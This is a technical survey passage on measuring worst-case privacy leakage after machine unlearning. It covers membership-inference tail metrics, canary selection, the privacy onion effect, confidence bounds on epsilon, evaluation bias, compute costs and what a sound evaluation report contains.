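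A tail metric can show a difference between unlearning methods that look similar on average. On the vulnerable images in the mixed set, SCRUB and GA+ have almost the same attack accuracy and nearly equal accuracy gaps. Yet at an FPR of 1%, the attack identifies 22.75% of the images that GA+ has unlearned and only 8.53% of those that SCRUB has. These figures come from a single run of each method with roughly 200 unseen images, so the FPR allows only about two false alarms. Over ten runs, the attack's TPR against SCRUB averaged 11.8%. The paper gives no such average for GA+, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

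Vulnerable images were also harder for SCRUB to forget in a mixed set than on their own. Naderloui and colleagues suspect this is because each update follows the average gradient of a batch, which may be too weak for the images that the model memorised most. When they sorted the forget set so that each batch held images memorised to a similar degree, the attack's accuracy against SCRUB fell to 61% and its TPR to 3%. That supports the explanation, although a developer would first have to identify the memorised images, typically by training many more models. NegGrad+ fits the pattern less well, since its TPR was slightly higher when the vulnerable images were on their own. The researchers also tuned each method separately for each forget set, which could account for some of the differences.

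In practice, vulnerable images are unlikely to make up half of a forget set. When they made up only 5%, the attack on SCRUB still had an accuracy of 68.5% and a TPR of 8.7%, so unlearning can fail exposed people even when there are few of them.

### The choice of targets matters more than the choice of per-example attack

RULI changes both the attack and its targets, so either change could explain a higher score. Naderloui and colleagues separated the two effects by running RULI and their own version of U-LiRA on both kinds of target. The results below are for SCRUB, averaged over ten runs, with accuracy followed by the TPR at an FPR of 1%.

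| Targets | U-LiRA | RULI |
|---|---|---|
| Random images from one class | 53.75%, 1.13% | 53.32%, 1.7% |
| Vulnerable images in a mixed forget set | 62.8%, 8.6% | 65.5%, 11.8% |

Targeting vulnerable images multiplies the TPR by about seven under either attack, while switching from U-LiRA to RULI multiplies it by only about 1.5. An evaluator who already has U-LiRA would therefore gain far more from targeting vulnerable images than from adopting the newer attack.

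A population attack is inadequate even when it targets vulnerable images. On such images, RULI's TPR was on average about 12 times that of a population attack for CIFAR-10 and about nine times for CIFAR-100.

The researchers chose images that were exposed before unlearning and tested them afterwards. This did not guarantee a high score, because a good unlearning method could have made those images safe. The choice may even miss some of the worst cases, since an image that was safe after training can become exposed through over-unlearning.

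The pattern also appeared on a model with good accuracy. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained image model for two epochs on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, and it reached at least 84% accuracy on new images. After unlearning with SCRUB, RULI's TPR at an FPR of 1% was 6% on random images and 10.9% on vulnerable images planted among others. A population attack on the same vulnerable images had a TPR of 1%, no better than guessing.

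### Choosing canaries

A canary is an example that an evaluator picks or plants because a model is especially likely to expose it. The vulnerable images in RULI's mixed forget sets are canaries. Evaluators use canaries partly to save computation. Aerni and colleagues needed 20,000 models to score every CIFAR-10 image separately, but could use 64 with canaries. Each of their 500 canaries was in the training data of half of those 64 models, which gave them 16,000 guesses about non-members, enough to allow 16 false alarms at an FPR of 0.1%.

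The shortcut works only if the canaries are about as exposed as the worst-protected real example. The TPR was only 63% for the 500 most exposed images, compared with 99.9% for the single most exposed one. Aerni and colleagues came much closer to the worst case with 500 images they had randomly mislabeled.

Wrong labels work well because a model cannot infer them from other images and has to memorise each one. Unusual images can become less useful if too many are of the same kind. For example, a model that trains on hundreds of images of boats on land learns that boats can be on land.

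Canaries also have to suit the method under test. Aerni and colleagues examined five heuristic privacy defences, none of which involves unlearning. One of them, SELENA, trains several models on overlapping parts of the data, then trains a final model using, for each image, only the predictions of models not trained on that image. On images with wrong labels, the attack's TPR at an FPR of 0.1% was 13.8%. It rose to 52.7% when each of those images had a duplicate that could also be in the training data, because a model not trained on one copy might have been trained on the other.

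Another defence learns mainly from images without their labels, so a wrong label makes little difference to what it memorises. Images from a different dataset worked better as canaries than mislabelled ones, and gave a TPR of up to 65% for an attacker with access to the model's internal outputs.

Across the five defences, the TPR was between two and more than 50 times as high on suitable canaries as on random images. A defence that trains its final model only on synthetic images looked the most private on random images but was the second worst on canaries, with a TPR of 72.2%. This is strong evidence that averages can mislead people choosing between privacy defences, but only indirect evidence about unlearning. An evaluator would still have to find the canaries that are hardest for a given unlearning method.

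### Rare details in text

We cannot tell which people are most exposed from unusual photographs. *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies personal details in text. One of its datasets consists of emails from the American energy company Enron, in which Houston's telephone area code appears 135,307 times and Allentown's once. A random forget set will therefore almost never include the rarest codes.

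One experiment used fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 and Llama-2 7B to compare three forget sets of equal size. The first contained random emails with phone numbers. The second contained the same emails with every area code changed to the rarest one, so any difference in leakage between the first two sets had to come from the area code. The third contained emails that really had rare area codes.

Their measure, PrivLeak, compares an attack's AUC on the unlearned and retrained models:

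PrivLeak = (AUC on unlearned model − AUC on retrained model) / AUC on retrained model

A PrivLeak of zero is ideal, and a negative value indicates over-unlearning. If the AUC on the retrained model is 0.5, a PrivLeak of 0.3 means the AUC on the unlearned model is 0.65. The next table gives results for GPT-2 under an attack that uses the least likely words in each text. Langevin unlearning adds noise during both the original training and unlearning.

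| Method | Random emails | Same emails with the rarest code | Emails with real rare codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.300 | 0.447 | 0.524 |
| SCRUB | 0.295 | 0.450 | 0.527 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.151 | 0.242 | 0.171 |
| Langevin unlearning | 0.160 | 0.258 | 0.264 |

Emails with rare codes leaked more in every row, but most of the difference came from training and was there before unlearning. SCRUB left all three groups almost as exposed as before. Langevin unlearning roughly halved the leakage for each group, so people with rare codes were still more exposed than others.

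Wei and colleagues report that leakage was at least 20% higher for the rare groups in most of their tests, but some results for Llama-2 showed the opposite pattern. Under an attack based on the model's loss, gradient ascent gave a PrivLeak of −0.562 on random emails and −0.464 on those with real rare codes. The model had over-unlearned both groups, but the random emails were easier to detect.

"Minority" in this work means any group that shares a value uncommon in the data, such as an area code, an email domain or the year of a court judgment. The experiments did not test ethnic or other demographic minorities, whose records may or may not be unusual in a given dataset. They used population attacks, and PrivLeak averages over each group. Wei and colleagues propose reporting the worst result of the three forget sets, which would reveal a badly protected group but could still miss one very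 exposed person within it.

### People who did not ask for deletion

Most unlearning tests ignore the retain set. Hayes and colleagues found that several methods made many retained images easier to identify. NegGrad+ was the worst, and the attack did better on nearly 70% of retained images after unlearning. This is likely because these methods continue training on the retain set, so the model has more opportunity to memorise it. The percentage counts every increase, however small, so it does not show how many people would be in serious danger.

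*The Privacy Onion Effect* showed in 2022 that full retraining does not solve this problem. The study trained 200,000 small models to measure how exposed each CIFAR-10 image was, removed the 5,000 most exposed images and trained new models on the remaining 45,000. Before the removal, LiRA's TPR at an FPR of 0.01% was 1.5% over all images and 0.1% over the 45,000 that would stay. After retraining, the TPR on those 45,000 was 0.6%. The average over the whole training set had fallen from 1.5% to 0.6%, but the remaining images were, on average, easier to identify as training data than before.

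The effect depended on which images the researchers removed. Removing 5,000 random images, or the 5,000 least exposed, made almost no difference. When they replaced the missing images with 5,000 unrelated ones that had random labels, the remaining images were still more exposed than expected, so they ruled out the idea that the model had simply gained room to memorise something else. Their explanation is that an unusual image partly hides others like it, so removing it makes the next most unusual ones stand out.

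Deleting a few images can be enough to expose another. For ten images that the removal had exposed most, LiRA's accuracy rose from about 71% to 90%. Removing just the 25 images with the greatest influence on each target raised it to about 82%. The same test on ten randomly chosen images raised accuracy by only about four percentage points. Removing just one or two near-duplicates raised it by about 21 points for the five images most affected. So if two people have almost identical records and one asks for deletion, the other may lose much of their protection.

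It is unclear how often real deletion requests would have this effect. Deletions that resemble a random sample should do little harm, but people who learn that a model exposes them may be the most likely to request deletion.

*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* reports that, after retraining without the forget set, an older population attack classified 90.87% of the whole CIFAR-10 retain set as members, up from 80.27% before. On TinyImageNet, the share rose from 72.30% to 83.43%. These figures are recall without the corresponding FPR, so the attack may have become more likely to classify any image as a member.

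*Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models* (Gu, He and Chen, 2025) measured risk for each example, using 500 models trained on random halves of the data. It tested three heuristic unlearning methods, including SalUn and selective synaptic dampening. In ordinary models, most forgotten examples became safer, but a small share became more exposed. In models trained with differential privacy, all the forgotten examples became safer, but some retained examples appeared to exceed the developer's promised ε. The number that appeared to exceed it was higher when the forget set contained the riskiest examples.

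In theory, heuristic unlearning could weaken a differential privacy guarantee, because the guarantee covers further changes to a model only if they do not use the private data again without protection, and heuristic unlearning usually does use it. Gu and colleagues' experiment is less conclusive about how many people lose protection. Each example was absent from only about 250 models, so a single false alarm means an FPR of 0.4%. They also took the highest ratio of TPR to FPR over all thresholds and gave no confidence intervals, so some of the apparent violations could be due to chance.

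### Where the tail is small

ℓ1-sparse did best in the RULI experiments on CIFAR-10. Even on vulnerable images in a mixed forget set, the attack's TPR was 1.9% at an FPR of 1%, and over ten runs it averaged 1.4%. For this method and dataset, a good average did not hide a badly exposed group, at least not from this attack. The result was weaker on TinyImageNet, where the TPR was 0.8% on random images and 6.3% on vulnerable ones planted among others.

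Both unlearning methods lowered accuracy on vulnerable images that stayed in the training data. A retrained CIFAR-10 model classified 96.19% of these images correctly, compared with 70.10% after SCRUB and 45.10% after ℓ1-sparse unlearning. Naderloui and colleagues suggest that removing so many weights in ℓ1-sparse unlearning made the model forget unusual images in general, including those it was meant to keep. That model still classified 94.84% of the whole retain set correctly, so average accuracy barely reflected the loss.

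Adding noise during training can also leave fewer records highly exposed. Aerni and colleagues trained a model with a differentially private method but added so little noise that the formal guarantee (ε above 100 million) was worthless. The model reached 91% accuracy on new images, and attacks on heuristic defences with similar accuracy had a TPR on canaries at least 5.5 times as high. In the language-model experiments, Wei and colleagues found that Langevin unlearning, the only method they tested that adds noise, best balanced privacy and performance.

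Noise gave weaker protection when Aerni and colleagues raised accuracy to around 92%. They cite Vitaly Feldman's proof that, when data contain many rare cases, a classifier has to memorise some training labels to reach the best possible accuracy. A model that classifies an unusual case correctly only because it memorised a similar one may inevitably reveal that the similar case was in its training data.

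## Can worst-case leakage be measured reliably and at a bearable cost?

If accurate models have to memorise some unusual records, evaluators need to find out how exposed those records are. This is difficult because tail metrics depend on rare events. The TPR at an FPR of 0.1% depends on a handful of unseen examples that happen to score high, and measuring one person's leakage requires training many models with and without that person's data. About a hundred models are enough to measure leakage fairly well for a group of vulnerable examples, but measuring it for a single person takes thousands, which is practical only for small models.

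### How few examples a tail rate depends on

Naderloui and colleagues selected 600 vulnerable images for their canary test. They kept 100 of them in the training data throughout, because removing a whole layer of exposed images can expose others, and used the remaining 500 as targets. They trained the model on 250 of the targets and then unlearned them, and left the other 250 out of training. The FPR is measured on those left-out images, so an FPR of 1% is only two or three images, and each extra false alarm adds 0.4 percentage points.

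A test on 250 unseen examples is too small to confirm a very low FPR, even if the attack makes no false alarms. If the true FPR were 1.2%, the attack would still have about a 5% chance of making none, since 0.988²⁵⁰ is about 0.05. At 95% confidence, the evaluator can conclude only that the FPR is below about 1.2%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 unseen examples with no false alarms, or about 4,700 with one.

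Kravchik Taub, Grabovski and colleagues (2026) used a larger sample in *LeakBoost* to test an attack on ordinary image classifiers. Their attacker can read the model's internal activations and adjusts an image of random noise until the model responds to it much as it does to the target image. The attacker then runs an existing membership attack on the adjusted image. The test used 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, so an FPR of 0.1% meant ten false alarms. The researchers consider lower rates too unstable to compare. Even with ten false alarms, the true FPR could be between about 0.05% and 0.18%.

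That is precise enough to detect large differences but not small ones. On one network trained on CIFAR-10, the new attack had a TPR of 3.05% at an FPR of 0.1%, while the older attacks reached at most 0.13%. On another network, trained on CIFAR-100, the figures were 0.28% and 0.21%, or 28 members against 21, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### From counts to a lower bound on ε

Suppose that an attack flags 57 of 250 unlearned examples and 2 of 250 unseen ones. The TPR is 22.8% and the FPR 0.8%, so with δ = 0 the point estimate is

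ε ≈ ln(0.228 / 0.008) ≈ 3.4

A more cautious evaluator replaces both rates with Clopper–Pearson limits, which allow for chance. The upper limit on the FPR is the rate at which an attack would make two or fewer false alarms only 2.5% of the time, here about 2.9%. The lower limit on the TPR is the rate at which it would score 57 or more hits only 2.5% of the time, here about 17.7%. Both limits hold together with at least 95% confidence, which gives

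ε ≥ ln(0.177 / 0.029) ≈ 1.8

Comparing these figures with a guarantee relative to retraining requires halving them, to 1.7 and 0.9. If a developer claimed ε = 1, the point estimate of 1.7 would seem to refute the claim, but the cautious bound of 0.9 would not.

The next table applies the same calculation to other results.

| Unlearned examples flagged | Unseen examples flagged | Point estimate of ε | Lower bound at 95% confidence |
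|---|---|---|---|
| 57 of 250 | 2 of 250 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| 57 of 250 | 0 of 250 | infinite | 2.5 |
| 570 of 2,500 | 20 of 2,500 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| 250 of 250 | 0 of 250 | infinite | 4.2 |

With 250 examples in each group, even a perfect attack cannot establish an ε above 4.2. This ceiling rises by only about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in the sample. Liu and Xiong give a ceiling of 5.6 for 1,000 trials. Sarmasarkar and colleagues reached a ceiling of about 10.2 with 200,000 test points, which was feasible because they were auditing very simple models.

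At the other extreme, they tried an older kind of audit in which the attacker has to tell apart models that have unlearned two different forget sets. The attacker made no mistakes in ten runs, yet the lower bound on ε was zero. That result is consistent with five runs for each forget set, because after five runs without an error the true error rate could still be as high as 52%. Ten error-free runs for each set would have given a lower bound of about 0.8.

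Their main audit of the heuristic methods also used ten evaluation runs per method, but it produced bounds of around 80 for some of them on CIFAR-100. Bounds this high were possible because each run supplied 3,000 guesses instead of one, although they describe the whole forget set, not any one person.

### Examples that share a model

Clopper–Pearson limits assume that each example provides independent evidence, but 250 examples tested on one model all depend on the same training run. If that run happened to memorise more than usual, many of them will look exposed at once. If the results for any two examples have a correlation of just 0.01, the variance of the TPR is about 3.5 times what it would be if they were independent, and the 250 examples give only as much information as about 72 independent ones.

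Canaries can also interfere with each other. Liu and Xiong point out that a model learns the same features from similar images with the same label, so fitting any one of them requires less memorisation. In their tests on CIFAR-10, increasing the number of ordinary images used as canaries lowered both the attack's AUC and the estimated ε. An evaluator who adds canaries to get narrower confidence intervals may therefore measure less leakage.

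An evaluator has to repeat the training to learn how much a method's results vary from run to run. For instance, Naderloui and colleagues measured SCRUB's TPR on vulnerable images at 8.5% in a single run, but at 11.8% on average over ten. They had picked the best unlearning result for the single run, which would tend to make the leakage look smaller.

A theorem by Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, which Liu and Xiong restate, allows an audit of differential privacy with one training run. The auditor flips a coin for each canary to decide whether it goes into the training data, trains one model, and then guesses the flips, abstaining when unsure. If training satisfies ε-differential privacy, the number of correct guesses is no more likely to reach any given total than the number of heads in as many flips of a coin that lands heads with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

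For example, 90 correct guesses out of 100 give a point estimate of ln(0.9 / 0.1), or 2.2, and a lower bound of about 1.6 at 95% confidence. The theorem doesn't require the canaries to be independent, because the coin flips are independent. Interference between canaries makes the guesses less accurate and lowers the bound, but the bound remains valid.

This result does not apply directly to unlearning audits, because it relies on a guarantee for each record and not for a whole forget set. Sarmasarkar and colleagues therefore had to derive a new bound. They also combined several runs because each canary gave a weaker signal.

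### One person's ε

Measuring a single person's leakage avoids the problem of shared models, since every observation comes from a different training run. But it requires many runs. In the fullest version of the competition's test, Triantafillou and colleagues compared 1,024 unlearned models with 1,024 retrained ones. They discarded any rule that made errors on only one of the two groups, so the smallest usable error rate was 1 in 1,024. The largest finite ε was therefore ln(1,023), or about 6.9, although they describe the practical maximum as roughly 6.

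Anyone far more exposed than that would probably produce no errors and get an infinite ε, so the test could not distinguish a true value of 15 from a true value of 30. The individual estimates are also not confidence bounds. With one error in each group, the estimate is 6.9, but the data support a lower bound of only about 5.2. When the estimate is infinite, the data support a lower bound of about 5.6.

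The estimates also tend to be too high, because the organisers tried many thresholds for each person and kept the one that gave the largest ε. Suppose unlearning has worked perfectly for Anna, so her logits from unlearned and retrained models follow the same distribution. The evaluator ranks all 2,048 logits and looks for a threshold above which most models are unlearned. Each of the top four models is equally likely to come from either group, so there is a 5 in 16 chance that at most one of them is retrained. Some threshold then has at least three times as many unlearned models as retrained ones above it, and the estimate is at least ln 3, or about 1.1.

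The same error is equally likely at the bottom of the ranking, in the opposite direction. An evaluator who tries every threshold would therefore report an ε of at least 1.1 for Anna slightly more than half the time, even though her true ε is zero.

Picking out the worst-protected person adds a second bias. Suppose all 1,000 people in a forget set have a true TPR of 1%, and an evaluator tests each of them on 100 models. The attack succeeds once per person on average, but there is a 97% chance that it succeeds at least five times on someone, who will then appear to have a TPR of 5% or more. If the evaluator tested that person on 100 new models, the measured TPR would probably fall back to around 1%.

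This bias grows with the number of people, so a method tested on 10,000 people will tend to have a higher maximum than the same method tested on 100. The competition's organisers considered both the maximum and quantiles, such as the ε that only 1% of people exceed, but preferred their points system because it was more detailed. A quantile would still have been a more stable summary of the tail than the maximum.

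### Choosing on one set of runs and measuring on another

An evaluator can remove both biases by making every choice on one set of runs and measuring leakage on another. The evaluator uses the first set to fit the attack, fix the threshold and select the people who look most exposed, then applies those choices unchanged to new models. In Sarmasarkar and colleagues' audit, the lower bound is valid only because the runs used to prepare the attack are independent of the runs used to score it. Kravchik Taub and colleagues likewise tuned their attack on 2,000 members and 2,000 non-members that they did not use for the final results.

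Triantafillou and colleagues checked how much the choice of threshold had affected their scores. They picked each person's threshold using 1,024 models of each kind and measured its errors on 1,024 new ones. The methods' forgetting scores rose, so the original test had overstated leakage. The change was not severe, but the forgetting score is an average and may not reflect larger changes for a few people.

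During the check, some thresholds that had produced a few errors on the first set produced none on the second, which made ε impossible to compute under the organisers' rules. They smoothed the second set's distribution so that it had a little probability everywhere, but this made ε at the extremes depend partly on how they did the smoothing. Clopper–Pearson limits would have handled the zeros without smoothing.

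New data does not remove the need to correct for testing several people at once. If an evaluator tests 1,000 people at 95% confidence, up to 50 of the lower bounds can be expected to be wrong. The usual correction divides the permitted chance of error by the number of people, which lowers the bounds only modestly. With 1,024 models of each kind and no errors, the lower bound for one person chosen in advance is 5.6. Correcting for ten people reduces it to about 5.1, and correcting for 1,000 people to about 4.6. An evaluator can therefore screen everyone on the first set of runs and retest a large share of them on the second. Retesting many people is sensible because LiRA's list of the most exposed examples changes from run to run.

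Developers can also bias a test by tuning an unlearning method against the attack used to evaluate it. Grimes and colleagues ran 100 trials for each unlearning method to find the settings that kept the model's accuracy high and brought a simple attack's accuracy closest to 50%. Reporting only that attack's accuracy would have biased the evaluation, because they had chosen the settings to optimise it. They found that methods that resisted the simple attack did not always resist stronger ones.

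The competition had a similar problem, because teams could see their scores on a public leaderboard and adjust their algorithms in response. Before awarding the prizes, the organisers retested the entries on a new split of the data into people to forget and people to keep. This guards against luck with a particular forget set, but the teams had still designed their methods to do well on this kind of score.

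### What the tests cost

Grimes and colleagues describe a test that requires an especially large amount of computation. The researchers who introduced SCRUB adapted online LiRA to unlearning by training 256 shadow models and running the unlearning algorithm on 10,000 random forget sets for each model. Testing one method this way takes more than 2.5 million unlearning runs, which would occupy a single processor for nearly five years at one minute per run.

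Later tests need far fewer runs, but they also measure different things. The counts below are for one unlearning method and leave out tuning.

| Test | Models trained | Unlearning runs | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early online LiRA test | 256 | 2,560,000 | Leakage across many random forget sets |
| Competition, fullest version | 40,960 | 20,480 | Each person's ε, up to about 6.9, with 20 repetitions |
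| Competition, as run in 2023 | 513 | 512 | Each person's ε, up to about 6.2 |
| Audit of certified methods | 1,100 | 1,100 | A lower bound on ε for the whole forget set |
| RULI | 90, plus targets | 90, plus targets | TPR for a group of vulnerable examples |
| Audit of heuristic methods | 60 | 60 | A lower bound on ε for the whole forget set |
| Offline LiRA | Shadow models without the target | 1 | Leakage under a weaker attack |

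Offline LiRA needs only one unlearning run, so it particularly suits developers who unlearn repeatedly and have a new model to test after each round of deletions. Grimes and colleagues removed 1% of the training data at a time for about 40 rounds. One method, BadTeach, quickly reduced the model to random guessing, which a test after a single deletion would have missed. These results are for accuracy; running a strong privacy attack after each round would have taken far longer.

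RULI saves computation by using every shadow model for all of its targets. Each model trains on two thirds of the targets and then unlearns half of those, so a third are unlearned, a third are retained and a third were never used in training. The roles rotate, and after 90 models each target has been in each role 30 times.

Naderloui and colleagues estimate that testing 1,200 targets with RULI takes about 36 times the compute of training one shadow model, compared with about 270 times for U-LiRA. The RULI figure seems to count only 30 shadow models, each taking 1.2 times the usual compute. Counting all 90 would raise it to 108 times, still less than half of U-LiRA's. However, 30 observations per role are too few to estimate one person's FPR at 1%, let alone at 0.1%. RULI can detect leakage from a vulnerable group, but it cannot reliably measure each member's exposure.

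Auditing certified methods took more computation than auditing heuristic ones because it needed 50 practice runs for each of the 20 possible batch selections. Those 1,000 runs came before the 100 that counted towards the result.

Single-run audits save the most computation. Liu and Xiong estimate that theirs achieves results similar to those of older differential privacy audits with about a thousandth as many training runs. Earlier single-run audits that used only the model's outputs were much weaker, and with 1,000 canaries and a claimed ε of 4, they could establish an ε of only about 1.3. Liu and Xiong's canaries pair random inputs with random labels, so learning one pair doesn't help the model with another. The auditor then checks whether the model scores the label it trained on higher than a newly drawn one.

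Such canaries are good for finding mistakes in privacy code, but they don't resemble real people's records. A model that unlearns random pairs well might still expose someone with an unusual medical history. Liu and Xiong also offer a version that runs alongside ordinary training on real data and gives the canaries a separate task so that they reduce accuracy less.

Tuning can take more computation than the final test. To compare the competition entries fairly with older methods, Triantafillou and colleagues tried 27 combinations of settings for most of the older methods. They scored each combination ten times, using 512 unlearned models each time, or about 138,000 unlearning runs per method. They acknowledge that such tuning is not always practical because their score takes so much computation.

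They also object that unlearning is pointless if a developer has to spend more on testing the method than on retraining the model. A developer could test a method once and use it for many requests, but only if it performs similarly on new forget sets, and several of the competition's leading entries did much worse on a second dataset. Testing in advance on the hardest forget sets that people are likely to request, and again whenever the model or the training data changes substantially, could reduce the risk of relying on a method that fails on later requests.

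For larger models, evaluators can restrict the test to fine-tuning, as Naderloui and colleagues did with TinyImageNet, which makes it practical to train 90 shadow models. This test measures leakage from the fine-tuning data but not from the pretraining data. Nobody is likely to pretrain a leading language model even 90 times for a privacy test, so these methods still can't measure worst-case leakage for people whose records were in the pretraining data.

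### What a sound report contains

A tail metric means little unless readers know what the attacker could access and do. Evaluators should report whether the attacker sees labels, probabilities or the model's parameters, whether they also have the original model, how many shadow models they can train, and how the threshold was set. A threshold fixed in advance on shadow models shows what an outsider could do, whereas choosing it using the target model's own members and non-members assumes a better-informed attacker.

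Readers also need to know how the evaluator chose the targets. Results for random and vulnerable examples belong in separate rows, because a few vulnerable examples hardly affect the rate for a random forget set. If the evaluator used an attack to select the vulnerable examples, the report should name the attack and confirm that selection and measurement used different runs.

Grimes and colleagues, like Carlini and colleagues, recommend plotting the ROC curve on logarithmic scales, which stretch the least certain part of the curve across much of the plot. In a test with 1,000 unseen examples, every point below an FPR of 1% depends on fewer than ten false positives. A shaded confidence band would show this uncertainty, and the curve should stop where the sample is too small to distinguish the FPR from zero.

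The evaluator should report the TPR at one or two FPRs chosen before the test, and the counts behind it. Kravchik Taub and colleagues also report the area under the ROC curve below an FPR of 1%. In their test, this area is based on 100 false alarms, while the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% is based on only ten. The area therefore varies less, but it averages over thresholds and people. An evaluator who converts the rates into ε should state δ, the confidence level and whether ε describes a comparison with retraining or between two unlearned models.

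The table below shows how the main figures might look for the hypothetical attack with 57 hits. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals computed as if the examples were independent, so an evaluator with several runs should also report how much the rates varied between runs.

| Vulnerable examples | Unlearned model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten examples flagged | 57 of 250 | 3 of 250 |
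| Unseen examples flagged | 2 of 250 | 2 of 250 |
| TPR | 22.8% (17.7% to 28.5%) | 1.2% (0.2% to 3.5%) |
| FPR | 0.8% (0.1% to 2.9%) | 0.8% (0.1% to 2.9%) |
| Lower bound on ε, δ = 0 | 1.8 | 0 |

The column for the retrained model is necessary because an attack can appear to succeed when nothing has leaked. The forgotten and unseen examples may differ by chance, or the evaluator may have tried many thresholds. If the retrained model also had a TPR of 20%, the 57 hits would be almost no evidence about the unlearning method.

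If the evaluator has the compute to train enough models to test people individually, the report should also show how leakage is distributed among them, as Grimes and colleagues propose. A histogram lets readers choose their own cut-off. The evaluator should also provide a baseline by splitting the retrained models into two halves and running the same test between them. If a tenth of the people have an ε above 1 in the baseline, finding a tenth above 1 after unlearning is no evidence of leakage.
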